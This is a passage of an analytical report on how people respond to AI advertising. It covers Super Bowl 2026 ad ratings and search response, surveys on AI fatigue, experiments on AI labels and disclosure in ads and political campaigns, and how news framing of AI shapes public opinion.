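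Viewers liked the AI adverts less than the others on average. USA TODAY Co.'s *Budweiser Wins USA TODAY's 38th Annual Ad Meter Competition* (2026) reports that about 190,000 people signed up for the newspaper's Ad Meter and rated every eligible Super Bowl commercial from 1 to 5. More About Advertising's *The big winners in a below par Super Bowl ad fest* (2026) lists all 54 scores, from 4.00 for Budweiser to 2.06 for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The ten adverts for or made with AI averaged 2.64, and the other 44 averaged 2.94. Seven of the ten were among the bottom 11.

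People who sign up to rate commercials probably care about them more than most viewers do, but other surveys found a similar gap. iSpot's *Super Bowl LX Ad Performance Report* put the average likeability of AI-focused adverts 11% below that of the rest. System1, a firm that tests adverts on consumers, scores them from 1.0 to 5.9 stars according to the emotions they produce. The 18% of the game's adverts that had an AI message averaged 2.1 stars, against 2.7 for all the adverts.

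Those figures don't support the title of the press release they come from, System1's *AI Killed Big Game Ad Effectiveness*. If the 18% of adverts with an AI message averaged 2.1 stars and the whole set averaged 2.7, the other adverts averaged about 2.8. The average for the whole game was 3.0 in 2025, so most of the decline would have remained without the AI adverts.

The averages also don't show that two of the night's best-liked adverts featured AI. Ring, which makes video doorbells, showed its AI helping a girl and her father find their lost dog, and Amazon showed the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining that its Alexa+ assistant was out to kill him. EMARKETER's *The top three Super Bowl ads tapped into emotion and brand recognition* reports that Ring's advert had the game's highest likeability score from iSpot, 755, ahead of Budweiser's, and that the Alexa+ advert came third with 729. The typical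 Super Bowl advert scores 641.

These successes suggest that viewers were responding to storytelling as much as to AI. iSpot's *Super Bowl, Sourced* (2026), published just before the game, noted that AI and cryptocurrency adverts had scored below those of other brands in recent years and had typically avoided being very funny or heartfelt. Such adverts would probably score lower than funny or heartfelt ones even if no AI were involved. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to show viewers the same story with and without the AI.

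Viewer surveys can also disagree about the same advert. Google's advert, in which a mother and her young son use Gemini to picture their new home, tied for 23rd on the Ad Meter but came fourth in a ranking by another polling firm, HarrisX (2026).

### Disliked adverts that sent people to their phones

Some adverts that viewers rated poorly were among the most effective at getting them to look up the product. EDO, a US firm that measures responses to television advertising, estimates the extra online activity, such as brand searches and website visits, immediately after an advert airs. EDO's *Every Super Bowl 2026 Ad* (2026) scores the game's median commercial at 100 and one that produces twice as much activity at 200.

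The table compares that index with the Ad Meter and with grades from Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management. CBS News' *Best and worst Super Bowl commercials of 2026 as rated by experts* (2026) lists the grades. Although that title refers to experts, the panel consists of students from the school's marketing club, led by Rucker and another professor, Tim Calkins, according to Kellogg School of Management's *The Kellogg Bowl* (2026). The students judge how well an advert is likely to work as marketing, not how much they enjoyed it.

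| Advert | Ad Meter rating (1 to 5) | Kellogg grade | EDO index (median 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3.33 | B | 105 |
| Amazon Alexa+ | 3.33 | C | 85 |
| Google Gemini | 2.94 | A | 81 |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.48 | C | 187 |
| Meta and Oakley glasses (two adverts) | 2.45 and 2.49 | B | 224 and 111 |
| Anthropic Claude | 2.45 | A | 280 |
| Wix | 2.38 | B | 60 |
| Salesforce | 2.32 | D | 271 |
| Svedka (made with AI) | 2.18 | D | 57 |
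| Microsoft Copilot | not listed | B | 18 |
| ai.com | not listed | F | 910 |

(EDO scores the glasses and Salesforce adverts separately for two brands each. The table gives the higher score.)

Anthropic's advert for Claude tied for 46th out of 54 for viewer liking on the Ad Meter, yet it drew almost three times the median response. Salesforce's advert came 51st and drew nearly as large a response. Across the ten AI adverts with both measures, the rank correlation between liking and response is about zero, so how much viewers liked these adverts didn't predict how many people looked them up.

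Search activity can be high even when average liking is low, because search data include only the people who looked up the product, while surveys also include viewers who were bored or annoyed. If 60% of 118 million viewers disliked an advert and 1% looked up the product, the website would still get more than a million visits.

People also search most for things they don't already know. The commercial for ai.com, a new service offering AI agents, urged viewers to claim a username without explaining much about what they would get. It had the highest response of any advert that night, and the website crashed, the trade publication Marketing Dive reported. Calkins, explaining the panel's F, told CBS News that it "wasn't clear what the product is". That confusion may have been one reason people looked it up. By contrast, Darden School of Business' *From AI to Americana* (2026) praised Microsoft's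 advert for demonstrating how Copilot helps people make decisions with data in Excel, but the advert's score of 18 was among the lowest. Viewers who already use Excel had little need to search for it.

Adverts for other products also showed a split between liking and response. The advert for Wegovy, a weight-loss drug newly available as a pill, had the same Ad Meter rating as Claude's and an even higher response score, at 374. Novartis' advert for prostate cancer screening came seventh on the Ad Meter but scored only 21 for response.

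But AI adverts did well as a group. EDO labelled 20 of the 98 entries in its ranking as AI-focused, and 12 of them scored above 100, compared with 31 of the other 78. EDO's *Ai.com, Universal Pictures, and Lay's Win Most Engaging Super Bowl LX Ads* (2026), a press release from the day after the game, reported that all but one of the seven adverts for AI platforms had beaten the median. However, it used preliminary data, and in the full ranking both Gemini and Copilot are below 100.

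Data on the following weeks partly support the high score for Claude. *Advertising insights for the AI industry* (Fine, 2026) used television and online data from the measurement firm Samba and found that Anthropic's campaign had the largest effect per showing of any in the AI category in the first quarter. But people who search for a product don't necessarily buy it, and some may only want to find out what the annoying advert was about. EDO argues that "opinions don't matter", but it sells this kind of measurement and so has a reason to say so.

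### What people posted about them

Reports of a backlash on social media rest on weaker evidence. Marketing Brew described the reception of the AI adverts as "sharply negative", citing the analytics company Meltwater, which found that nearly half of posts about them were negative. Meltwater's *Football's Big Game 2026 Commercials* (2026) gives a figure of about 52% negative for all the game's commercials. On those numbers, the response to the AI adverts was no more negative than the response to the commercials overall.

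Marketing Dive, however, attributes quite different figures to Meltwater, with 38.8% of the conversation about all the adverts positive and 42.6% neutral, which leaves less than 19% negative. Compared with those figures, the AI adverts look very unpopular. The two analyses may have covered different dates or posts, and until somebody reconciles them, we can't use them to tell whether AI adverts were received worse than others.

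Much of the criticism was about adverts made with AI rather than adverts for it. Dunkin', a coffee and doughnut chain, used AI to make its actors look younger and accounted for 37% of the conversation about "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI content. Complaints about an actor's strangely smooth face don't necessarily reflect people's opinions of chatbots.

The volume of posts was also small. Meltwater found that the commercials made up about 1% of the online conversation about the Super Bowl, and that about 6% of mentions of the commercials focused on AI. These figures imply that about six in every 10,000 posts about the Super Bowl mentioned the commercials and focused on AI.

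Other sentiment scores vary so much that they reflect the software more than the adverts. Marketing Brew reports that PeakMetrics rated about 15% of posts about ChatGPT and Claude as positive. In Digiday's *In the age of AI content, The Super Bowl felt old-fashioned*, Sprout Social puts positive sentiment at 41% for Anthropic's advert and 44% for OpenAI's. Both firms found the two rivals about level, which is probably the safest conclusion to draw.

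### Did viewers tire during the game?

AI adverts shown later in the evening tended to get a stronger response in EDO's ranking. If a flood of them wore people out within an evening, the later ones should have scored lower. The median score was 187 for the seven AI adverts before half-time and 255 for the five in the fourth quarter. The start-up Genspark showed the same advert at half-time and again an hour later, and its score rose from 115 to 255. Anthropic's two different adverts for Claude scored almost the same, 279 before kick-off and 280 in the first quarter.

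This is only weak evidence against fatigue. The later adverts were for different products, including ai.com, and viewers may have been readier to pick up their phones because the game was one-sided by then. A snack advert by Lay's scored 707 in the fourth quarter, while another scored 121 in the first. The searches do show that a dozen earlier AI adverts hadn't stopped people from looking up the next one, though not that people were enjoying themselves.

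### Whether people are tired of AI marketing

Many people tell pollsters they have had enough. The Harris Poll, a market-research firm, surveyed consumers in 2026 with the 4As, which represents US advertising agencies, and Infillion, an advertising technology company. They presented the results in June at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's annual festival in France.

In the most quoted result, 54% of respondents said the sheer amount of talk about AI was beginning to annoy them (Marketing Brew, 2026). This is quoted as annoyance with excessive AI marketing, but people also hear about AI from the news, managers and relatives. When asked about marketing specifically, 65% agreed that they would love it if brands never mentioned "meaningless AI marketing" again, though few people would disagree with a statement that already calls the marketing meaningless.

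The respondents were "global consumers", but The Harris Poll's (2026) account of the results doesn't give their number or countries, and the company provides the full methodology only on request. Readers therefore can't work out a margin of error or compare the 54% with US surveys. The partners also have an interest in the subject, since agencies are trying to persuade clients that human judgement is still worth paying for. The study's event page, *I Never Asked for This* (The Harris Poll, the 4As and Infillion, 2026), mentions earlier Harris research in which one in three consumers said they had disengaged from a brand they thought was too focused on AI. Disengagement is closer to behaviour than annoyance is, but the finding still relies on people's own accounts of what they did and why.

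Annoyance with advertising is common whatever the product. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that 81% of US consumers try to ignore adverts. In its October 2025 survey of 1,539 people, 52% said they take steps to block them, such as using an ad blocker or paying for a service without adverts. The Harris figures don't show how much of the irritation is about AI. A better survey would ask a random half of the sample about AI adverts and the other half, in the same words, about adverts for insurance or mobile phones. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure fatigue with AI in particular.

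A single survey can't show wearout either, because wearout is a change over time. People who are annoyed now may have disliked AI adverts from the first one they saw. Harris would need to ask the question again, preferably to the same people, and record how many adverts they had seen between surveys.

### From an advert to an opinion of AI

No published study appears to link how many AI adverts people saw to their attitude toward AI in general. The Super Bowl surveys measured liking for individual adverts, EDO measured interest in individual brands, and Harris asked about annoyance without counting exposure. None of these is a good substitute, because a person can like an advert and still think worse of the technology after seeing it. In Anthropic's commercial, a man asks a chatbot for help with a workout and it tries to sell him shoes. Viewers who laughed may have thought better of Claude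 and worse of chatbots. The Alexa+ advert was popular partly because it joked about AI killing people, a joke that could make that fear seem silly or bring it to mind.

National trends rule out only very large effects of advertising. The biggest AI companies more than tripled their US digital advertising in 2025, yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between August 2024 and June 2026. If the adverts had greatly improved or damaged opinion, something else must have offset the change. News about jobs, new products and people's own experience with chatbots could easily hide a smaller effect. Gains among enthusiasts could also have cancelled out losses among the wary.

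Asking people how many AI adverts they remember and what they think of AI would not show whether repeated advertising wins them over or wears them out, because people who already like or dislike AI may be quicker to notice the adverts. Viewing records from smart TVs would give a better count, but they wouldn't correct for advertisers targeting particular viewers.

An AI company could run a proper experiment by picking cities at random, stopping its adverts in half of them for several months, and surveying residents in both groups of cities before and after. It would learn only about its own adverts, because its competitors would keep advertising everywhere. It would also need many cities as well as thousands of interviews, because people in the same city see the same local news.

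## How people respond to AI as a selling point and to ads made with AI

Wearout happens after people see an advert repeatedly, but they can also resist an advert the first time they see it. They may recognise a sales tactic and discount it, or feel that a company is taking a choice away from them. Researchers described both reactions long before companies began advertising chatbots.

### Spotting a tactic and losing a choice

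In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people gradually learn how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and use that knowledge to decide how to respond. Once they recognise something as a tactic, they interpret it differently. A shopper who reads "only two left" on a website may hurry to buy. If she later notices the same message beside every product, she will stop treating it as information about stock and may think less of the seller. People may also recognise a tactic, decide it is fair and go along with it.

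In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Jack Brehm argued that when someone threatens a freedom people believe they have, they feel an urge to restore it, and that the urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. After Miami's county banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers there rated those detergents as more effective than did shoppers in Tampa, where stores still sold them.

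If a manufacturer relabels an unchanged washing machine "AI-powered", a shopper who hasn't seen the label before may take it as a sign of a better machine. A shopper who has already seen it on toothbrushes and toasters may conclude that the company is following a fashion. The persuasion knowledge model therefore predicts that the label will do worst on familiar products where the benefit is hard to see. A specific claim, such as "weighs the load and uses less water", should do better.

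Reactance theory barely applies to the washing machine, because she can buy another one. It applies more when her search engine adds AI summaries that she can't switch off. She has lost a choice she used to have, so she may resent the summaries even if they are good. An off switch should reduce the resentment, even among people who never use it. People who have only known the search engine with summaries should also mind them less.

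Most experiments on AI labels leave people free to turn the product down. They can therefore test persuasion knowledge much better than reactance.

### What the word "AI" does to purchase intentions

The best-known experiments on labeling products as AI are six that Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published in 2024. They surveyed more than 1,000 US adults about eight categories of products and services, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw those words was less likely to want the television.

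The label lowered purchase intentions in all eight categories. The effect was stronger for products people feel anxious about buying, such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics. Cicek and his colleagues attribute the drop to lower emotional trust, which means feeling less comfortable relying on something, as distinct from doubting that it works. They assigned the label at random but only measured trust, so their evidence that the label reduced purchase intentions is stronger than their evidence about why. People who have already lost interest in buying a television, for example, may also report trusting it less.

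The choice of comparison matters too. Rogelberg (2024), in *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?*, describes participants seeing products labelled either "AI-powered" or "high tech". Since "high tech" is a flattering description, an AI label could do worse than "high tech" without doing worse than a plain description. The television experiment is the fairer test because it left the words out for one group. Rogelberg also mentions about 200 participants, which probably refers to a single experiment, since six of that size would have about 1,200 in total.

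Neither account gives the size of the drop, but a later study of food offers a rough guide. In an experiment with 160 people, *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building* found an average purchase intention of 5.49 for food produced with AI and 5.87 for food produced traditionally, a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. Purchase intention was fairly high in both groups, but if you picked one person at random from each, the one offered traditional food would be more willing to buy about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

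AI can also make a product seem less authentic. Kim, Shin and Shin (2026), in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs*, found that this perceived loss of authenticity explained the effect of AI design on tourists' purchase intentions, and that cues verifying a souvenir's authenticity made tourists less sceptical. *How AI disclosure influences consumers' purchase intention toward AI-generated Chinese ethnic-minority fashion* found that people rated clothing designs in the style of the Tujia, an ethnic group in China, as less attractive, less useful and less authentic when they learned that AI had generated them. These results don't transfer easily to products such as washing machines, which people don't usually buy for their connection to a place or a people.

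### When the label helps or makes no difference

The same label can raise expectations of how well a product will work. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them it had no AI support in one round, predictive AI in another, and AI guided by a body sensor in a third. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers staged a connection error to make it convincing. When asked before each round, the students expected to do better with the supposed AI.

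Each student made 675 clicks on targets of different sizes and distances, and the mouse's supposed AI made no detectable difference to their speed or accuracy. It also didn't change how demanding they found the task or how usable they found the mouse. The study had so few participants that it could have missed small effects, and almost all of them studied science or technology. The study also didn't measure whether they would buy the mouse.

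People can expect a lot from AI yet have little trust in it. Langer and colleagues, cited by von Felten and colleagues, found that people considered the same system more competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer", but in some uses thought it less fair and trusted it less. That could explain why the label impresses someone trying out a mouse but puts off someone choosing a medical device, whose failure would be far more serious.

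AI can also increase purchase intentions when the alternative is a fallible human. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people considered companies that used either an AI system or a person to check the company's ethical conduct. Using AI instead of a person raised average purchase intention from 4.64 to 5.14 for products with little moral risk, and from 4.48 to 4.86 for those with more. Perhaps people think software has less reason to ignore misconduct.

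Studies of AI-designed products also conflict. *The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)*, a study of Chinese consumers, lists several that found AI design raised purchase intentions and several that found it lowered them. One explanation for the positive results is that AI designs seem novel. If so, the advantage should shrink as AI labels become common.

All these studies asked people what they would do, but Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people spend real money. Their three studies involved 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and AI designed other games alone. Other participants tried the games and said how much they would pay to keep playing. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the games AI had designed alone and 37 cents for those with a human designer.

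The researchers told only some of the buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, buyers who weren't told offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones, and those who were told offered 6.0 cents more. The informed buyers later recalled the designer correctly for 93% of games. The uninformed buyers couldn't tell the difference, and put the chance of a human designer at 59% for AI games and 58% for human games.

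The 0.8-cent difference between the two groups has a margin of error of roughly 6 cents, calculated from the published figures, so disclosure could have removed most of the AI games' advantage or nearly doubled it. But informed buyers clearly still preferred the AI games. They had played each game before naming a price, whereas someone reading a description of a television has to guess how good it is. A label probably matters less once people can judge the product for themselves.

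### What people say about ads made with AI

Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 79% of Americans had seen ads in the past 30 days that looked as if AI had made them. Asked about businesses using AI to create ads, 49% viewed it negatively, 19% positively and 32% neutrally.

| Group of US adults | View the practice negatively |
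|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
| Ages 30–44 | 51% |
| Ages 45–59 | 38% |
| Ages 60 and over | 46% |
| Democrats | 59% |
| Independents | 49% |
| Republicans | 36% |

Young adults are the most negative, although they are among the heaviest users of chatbots. Gallup notes that Republicans, the least negative group in the table, also trust businesses more to use AI responsibly.

Americans' views on AI in advertising depend on how it is used. If the business clearly discloses it, 75% accept AI for brainstorming or early drafts, and 53% accept it for the final text, images or video. But even with disclosure, 62% consider it unacceptable to create people or voices with AI, and 73% of adults under 30 do. Drafting help leaves a human in charge of the advert. An artificial person may seem deceptive, or seem to take a job from an actor, but the published results don't show which objection people had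 in mind.

Gartner's *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI in Consumer-Facing Content* (2026) reports another US survey, in which half of consumers said they would prefer to give their business to brands that don't use generative AI in their messages, advertising and content. Gartner advises brands to let customers opt out of such AI. Reactance theory supports that advice, but the survey didn't test it. The survey also didn't show that people would pay more or switch shops to act on their preference.

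People give milder answers when asked about the brand behind an AI-made advert. In early 2026, the survey company Cint asked about 1,000 people in each of the US and the UK how knowing that an advert was made entirely by AI would affect their perception of the brand. Cint's *AI* (2026) reports that 28% of Americans would think worse of the brand, 28% would think better of it, and 44% were neutral. In the UK, 34% would think worse of it and 23% better. People can dislike a practice without holding it against a particular company.

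### Political ads

Many voters say AI ads deceived them during the 2026 election campaign. On October 14, Rafferty (2026) reported a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research under the headline *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*. A version on a Detroit television station's website, edited about an hour later, has the same headline with 43% instead of 40%.

Both numbers are poor estimates of how many voters AI fooled. People would say yes only if they later realised or suspected that they had been fooled, so anyone still deceived would answer no. Others may have mistaken a genuine video for a fake. Some AI adverts aren't meant to fool anyone. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) points to cartoonish videos promoting Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, which worked more like memes than forgeries.

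Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 people in which 74% said campaigns should always disclose when they use AI to write or generate messages. Forty-five percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they learned the campaign had used AI for materials such as websites and adverts. That share probably overstates the votes a candidate would lose, because people answering a hypothetical question don't have to give up a candidate they otherwise prefer.

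Campaigns therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and disclaimers may harm honest advertisers too. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes research by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. Viewers who saw an AI disclaimer on a political advert reported more mistrust of its message, even when the advert contained no AI-generated material. The association's members make political adverts, so they have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm. But FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) also warns that advertising with AI could backfire on campaigns, though more than half of their consultants say they use AI regularly.

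### What people click on

People click on adverts made with AI about as often as on other adverts when nobody tells them AI was used. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest test, used data from Taboola, which places adverts on news sites such as NBC News and USA TODAY. In July 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for generating images. The full data cover 16.4 billion impressions between June and August that year.

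Advertisers chose when to use the tool, so a simple comparison could mislead. Exner and colleagues therefore compared 4,633 "sibling" adverts, which the same company had launched on the same day for the same product in the same campaign, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Overall, people clicked on 0.76% of showings with AI images and 0.65% of those with human-made images. But within sets of siblings, AI images had no advantage. After adjustments for other features of the adverts, they drew about 4% fewer clicks, with a margin of error from 13% fewer to 6% more. The overall rate seems to have been higher because advertisers used AI images more in campaigns that attracted more clicks anyway.

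The researchers then paid people to judge whether AI had made each image. Click rates varied with those judgements.

| Who made the image | Raters thought it human-made or weren't sure | Raters thought AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| A human | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Looking like AI went with fewer clicks for both kinds of image. When Exner and colleagues compared siblings and took other features into account, the gap between AI and human-made images came out as

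D = 0.287 − 0.518L

where L runs from 0 (raters are sure that a human made the image) to 1 (they are sure that AI did). D is the difference in the log odds of a click, which for click rates this low is almost the same as a proportional difference. An AI image that looks entirely human-made gets e^0.287, or 1.33, times as many clicks as a human-made image that looks equally human. When both look entirely like AI, the AI image gets 21% fewer. The two are level at an L of about 0.55, close to the point where raters aren't sure.

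People may punish adverts when they suspect AI, which would fit persuasion knowledge, but the study can't establish this because the researchers didn't assign the appearance of the images at random. Raters tended to attribute garish colours and displayed text to AI, and an ugly picture or a garbled word could put people off whether or not they think of AI. The analysis adjusts for many such features but can't capture everything that makes a picture bad.

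Raters also mistakenly thought AI had probably or definitely made 25% of the human-made images, and they failed to identify 59% of the AI-made ones. The 79% of Americans who told Gallup they had seen adverts that looked AI-made may therefore have been counting some human-made adverts and missing some AI-made ones. Taboola's tool made its images with Stable Diffusion 2, a 2022 model. Image generators have improved since, so AI-made adverts are probably harder to spot now.

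Two smaller tests found a clear advantage for AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes experiments by Anindya Ghose and colleagues in which adverts created entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts. The 19% result came from a field study on Google's advertising network, according to The Decoder. Adverts that experts had designed and AI had then modified did no better than the originals. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports that AI images also did better on Instagram, for a company that sells outdoor activities. Marketers checked those images against the brand's standards, and the system used test results to find the ones that worked, so the campaign didn't simply compare AI with a human designer.

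### What happens when advertisers admit it

Ghose and colleagues also found that telling people AI had made an advert cut its click rate by 31.5%. If that cut applied in full to an AI advert that would otherwise get 119 clicks for every 100 on a human-made one, the same advert would get about 82.

AI use can also reduce trust outside advertising. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises, participants trusted people less after learning that those people had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The reason given for using AI can soften the reaction. Li and Lu, also described in *Unspectacular Feed*, found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. Persuasion knowledge would predict this, because people judge the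 motive as well as the picture.

Falsely denying the use of AI is riskier than disclosing it. *AI-washing* (2025) asked participants to rate companies that said they did not use AI. The average attitude score was 3.39 when the company was telling the truth and 2.12 when it was secretly using AI. Purchase intentions were 3.06 and 1.95. These differences are large, at 0.97 and 0.78 standard deviations, but they depend on people finding out. An advertiser that says nothing avoids both the negative reaction to disclosure and the stronger reaction to a false denial, which helps explain why two-thirds of Cint's British respondents and nearly as many Americans think brands have a duty to disclose.

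Labels saying that AI wrote a message don't always make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The labels did not significantly affect how much the argument changed people's views.

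Other experiments did find a difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of such research, cites one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. In another experiment, by Böhm and colleagues, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice.

AI labels may affect clicks more because people decide whether to click before they know much. Someone scrolling past an advert can use the label as a reason to ignore it, whereas survey participants have to read the argument, and the buyers of computer games had already played them. If this is right, an AI label hurts a product mainly by stopping people from looking at it.

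### Who is making the promise

Persuasion also depends on source credibility, which is how expert and honest people think a speaker is. In a 1951 study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on nuclear submarines, for example, was attributed either to the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of students given a trusted source had moved towards the article's view, compared with 7% of those given a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claims but no longer connected them with the source.

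Americans don't find reassurances about AI very credible. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people how much they trusted two statements by "leaders in government and the technology industry". Of those surveyed, 36% trusted the promise that AI will bring productivity that benefits everyone, and 56% distrusted it. Fewer, 26%, trusted the claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67% distrusted it.

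The speakers were the same in both questions, so the difference in answers must come from the claims. Many people have probably seen AI speed up some task, which makes the promise about productivity easier to believe. They can't check a promise about future jobs, and they know that technology companies profit when customers and politicians stop worrying. The questions combine government and industry leaders, so the answers don't show which group people distrust more.

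Advertisers have an obvious interest in making a sale, but people can test some of their claims. A clerk who uses a chatbot at work knows whether it saves her time, so she doesn't need to trust the company that makes it about that. If the same company advertises that AI will create better jobs for everyone, she has to rely mostly on how credible she finds the company. Adverts about what a product does should therefore meet less resistance than adverts that promise what AI will do in the future.

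### Whether distrust of an advert spreads to AI

In 2007 Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie showed that people misled by one advert became more suspicious of later adverts, including those from companies not involved in the deception. If the same is true of AI claims, a company that sells an ordinary kettle as "AI-powered" could make people more suspicious of adverts from a company whose AI product works.

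Distrust can also spread from an advert's contents to the product it sells. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* found that shoppers felt uneasy when told that a fashion model was AI-generated. Associations such as artificiality also carried over to the clothes, even though AI had neither designed nor made them. Shoppers may also have found it harder to picture themselves in the clothes without seeing them on a real body.

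An experiment on news suggests that AI labels may not affect people's wider opinions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label didn't change their support for the policy the article described or make them more worried in general. A single label on one article is limited exposure, however, and people may react differently after months of adverts they think are fake.

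The surveys also do not show that distrust of adverts spreads to AI. Young adults dislike adverts made with AI and have become warier of AI overall, but they may dislike the adverts because they were already worried about jobs. Republicans are more tolerant of these adverts, which may also reflect an existing attitude, their greater trust in businesses.

People may also come to distrust everything on their screens rather than AI itself. In Gartner's survey, 68% of US consumers said they frequently wonder whether the content and information they see is real. Such a person might ignore a genuine charity appeal or doubt an authentic video of a politician, and still use a chatbot every day.

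## How the tone of news and other people's views shape judgement

People can discount an advert because they know who paid for it. News reports and friends' opinions are harder to dismiss, so they may do more to change what people think of AI. Few studies test this directly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys. Only 12.4% (about 31 studies) used survey experiments, and only 3.2% (about eight) analysed news.

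### Framing and the social amplification of risk

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects, such as risk or progress, stand out. It can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described it as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

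Journalists' frames usually differ in their facts too, because reporters have to decide what to leave out. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested two common frames in a nationally representative US survey. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box, a danger that can't be contained once released. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

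In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she hadn't committed. Facial recognition software had suggested her as a match for a woman on video, and the victim then picked out her photograph. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later. The New York Times framed the arrest as a story about biased technology, reporting that all six people known to have complained of such false accusations were Black, while Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work". The frame readers accept will probably influence whether they want limits on the software or better detectives.

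The story also had effects well beyond the original harm. Roger Kasperson and colleagues described how this happens in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). An event produces signals, such as a report or a lawsuit. Journalists, officials, campaigners and ordinary people pass these on, each selecting some details and adding an interpretation. Audiences connect the story with things they already worry about, then act on it. Their actions can affect people and companies that had nothing to do with the event. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules and helped turn Americans against nuclear power.

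In Woodruff's case, the direct harm was 11 hours in custody and a month of criminal charges. The signals were her lawsuit and the Times report, both in August 2023. Other outlets and civil liberties groups retold the story, which added to older worries about racism in policing and machines making decisions that affect people's lives. Within days the police chief announced limits on how officers could use the software. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* uses the arrest as an example of how left-leaning US outlets cover discrimination by AI. A reader in another state may remember only that AI got an innocent woman arrested, and so trust her bank's AI a little less.

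The Detroit police might not have changed their rules without the publicity, even though the word "amplification" suggests an overreaction. Kasperson and colleagues also described the opposite, attenuation, in which people hear too little about a serious risk and underestimate it. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure of the direct harm. For nuclear accidents, they can at least count deaths and measure radiation doses. There is no agreed figure for the harm AI has done, so nobody can calculate how far the public is overreacting or underreacting.

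### What coverage of AI is like

In *How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI* (2024), Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund examined 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Media attention to AI rose about tenfold after the release, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. Americans' concern about AI rose sharply over much the same period, so the tone of the news is a plausible cause.

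North American newspapers are more negative about AI than newspapers elsewhere, but they are more negative about other subjects too. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in four regions. They had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 that came up in the same search for "AI" but were mainly about something else. The table gives the predicted chance that an article was negative.

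| Type of article | North America | China, India and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
| Mainly about something else | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

The negative tone of North American AI coverage seems to reflect the region's news in general rather than particular hostility to AI. North American articles about AI were 18 to 20 points more negative than those from the other regions, but the gap on other subjects was similar, at 16 to 26 points. Within North America, AI articles were nearly 8 points less negative than articles on other subjects.

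The researchers' published instructions asked the models how each story represented AI, even if the story was about something else, but the models probably rated the tone of the whole story. If they had followed the instructions literally, stories that barely mention AI should have come out as neutral. In North America, though, the comparison articles had fewer neutral ratings relative to negative ones than the AI articles did. If the models did rate only the passing mentions of AI, the second row of the table can't show how negative the newspapers are in general.

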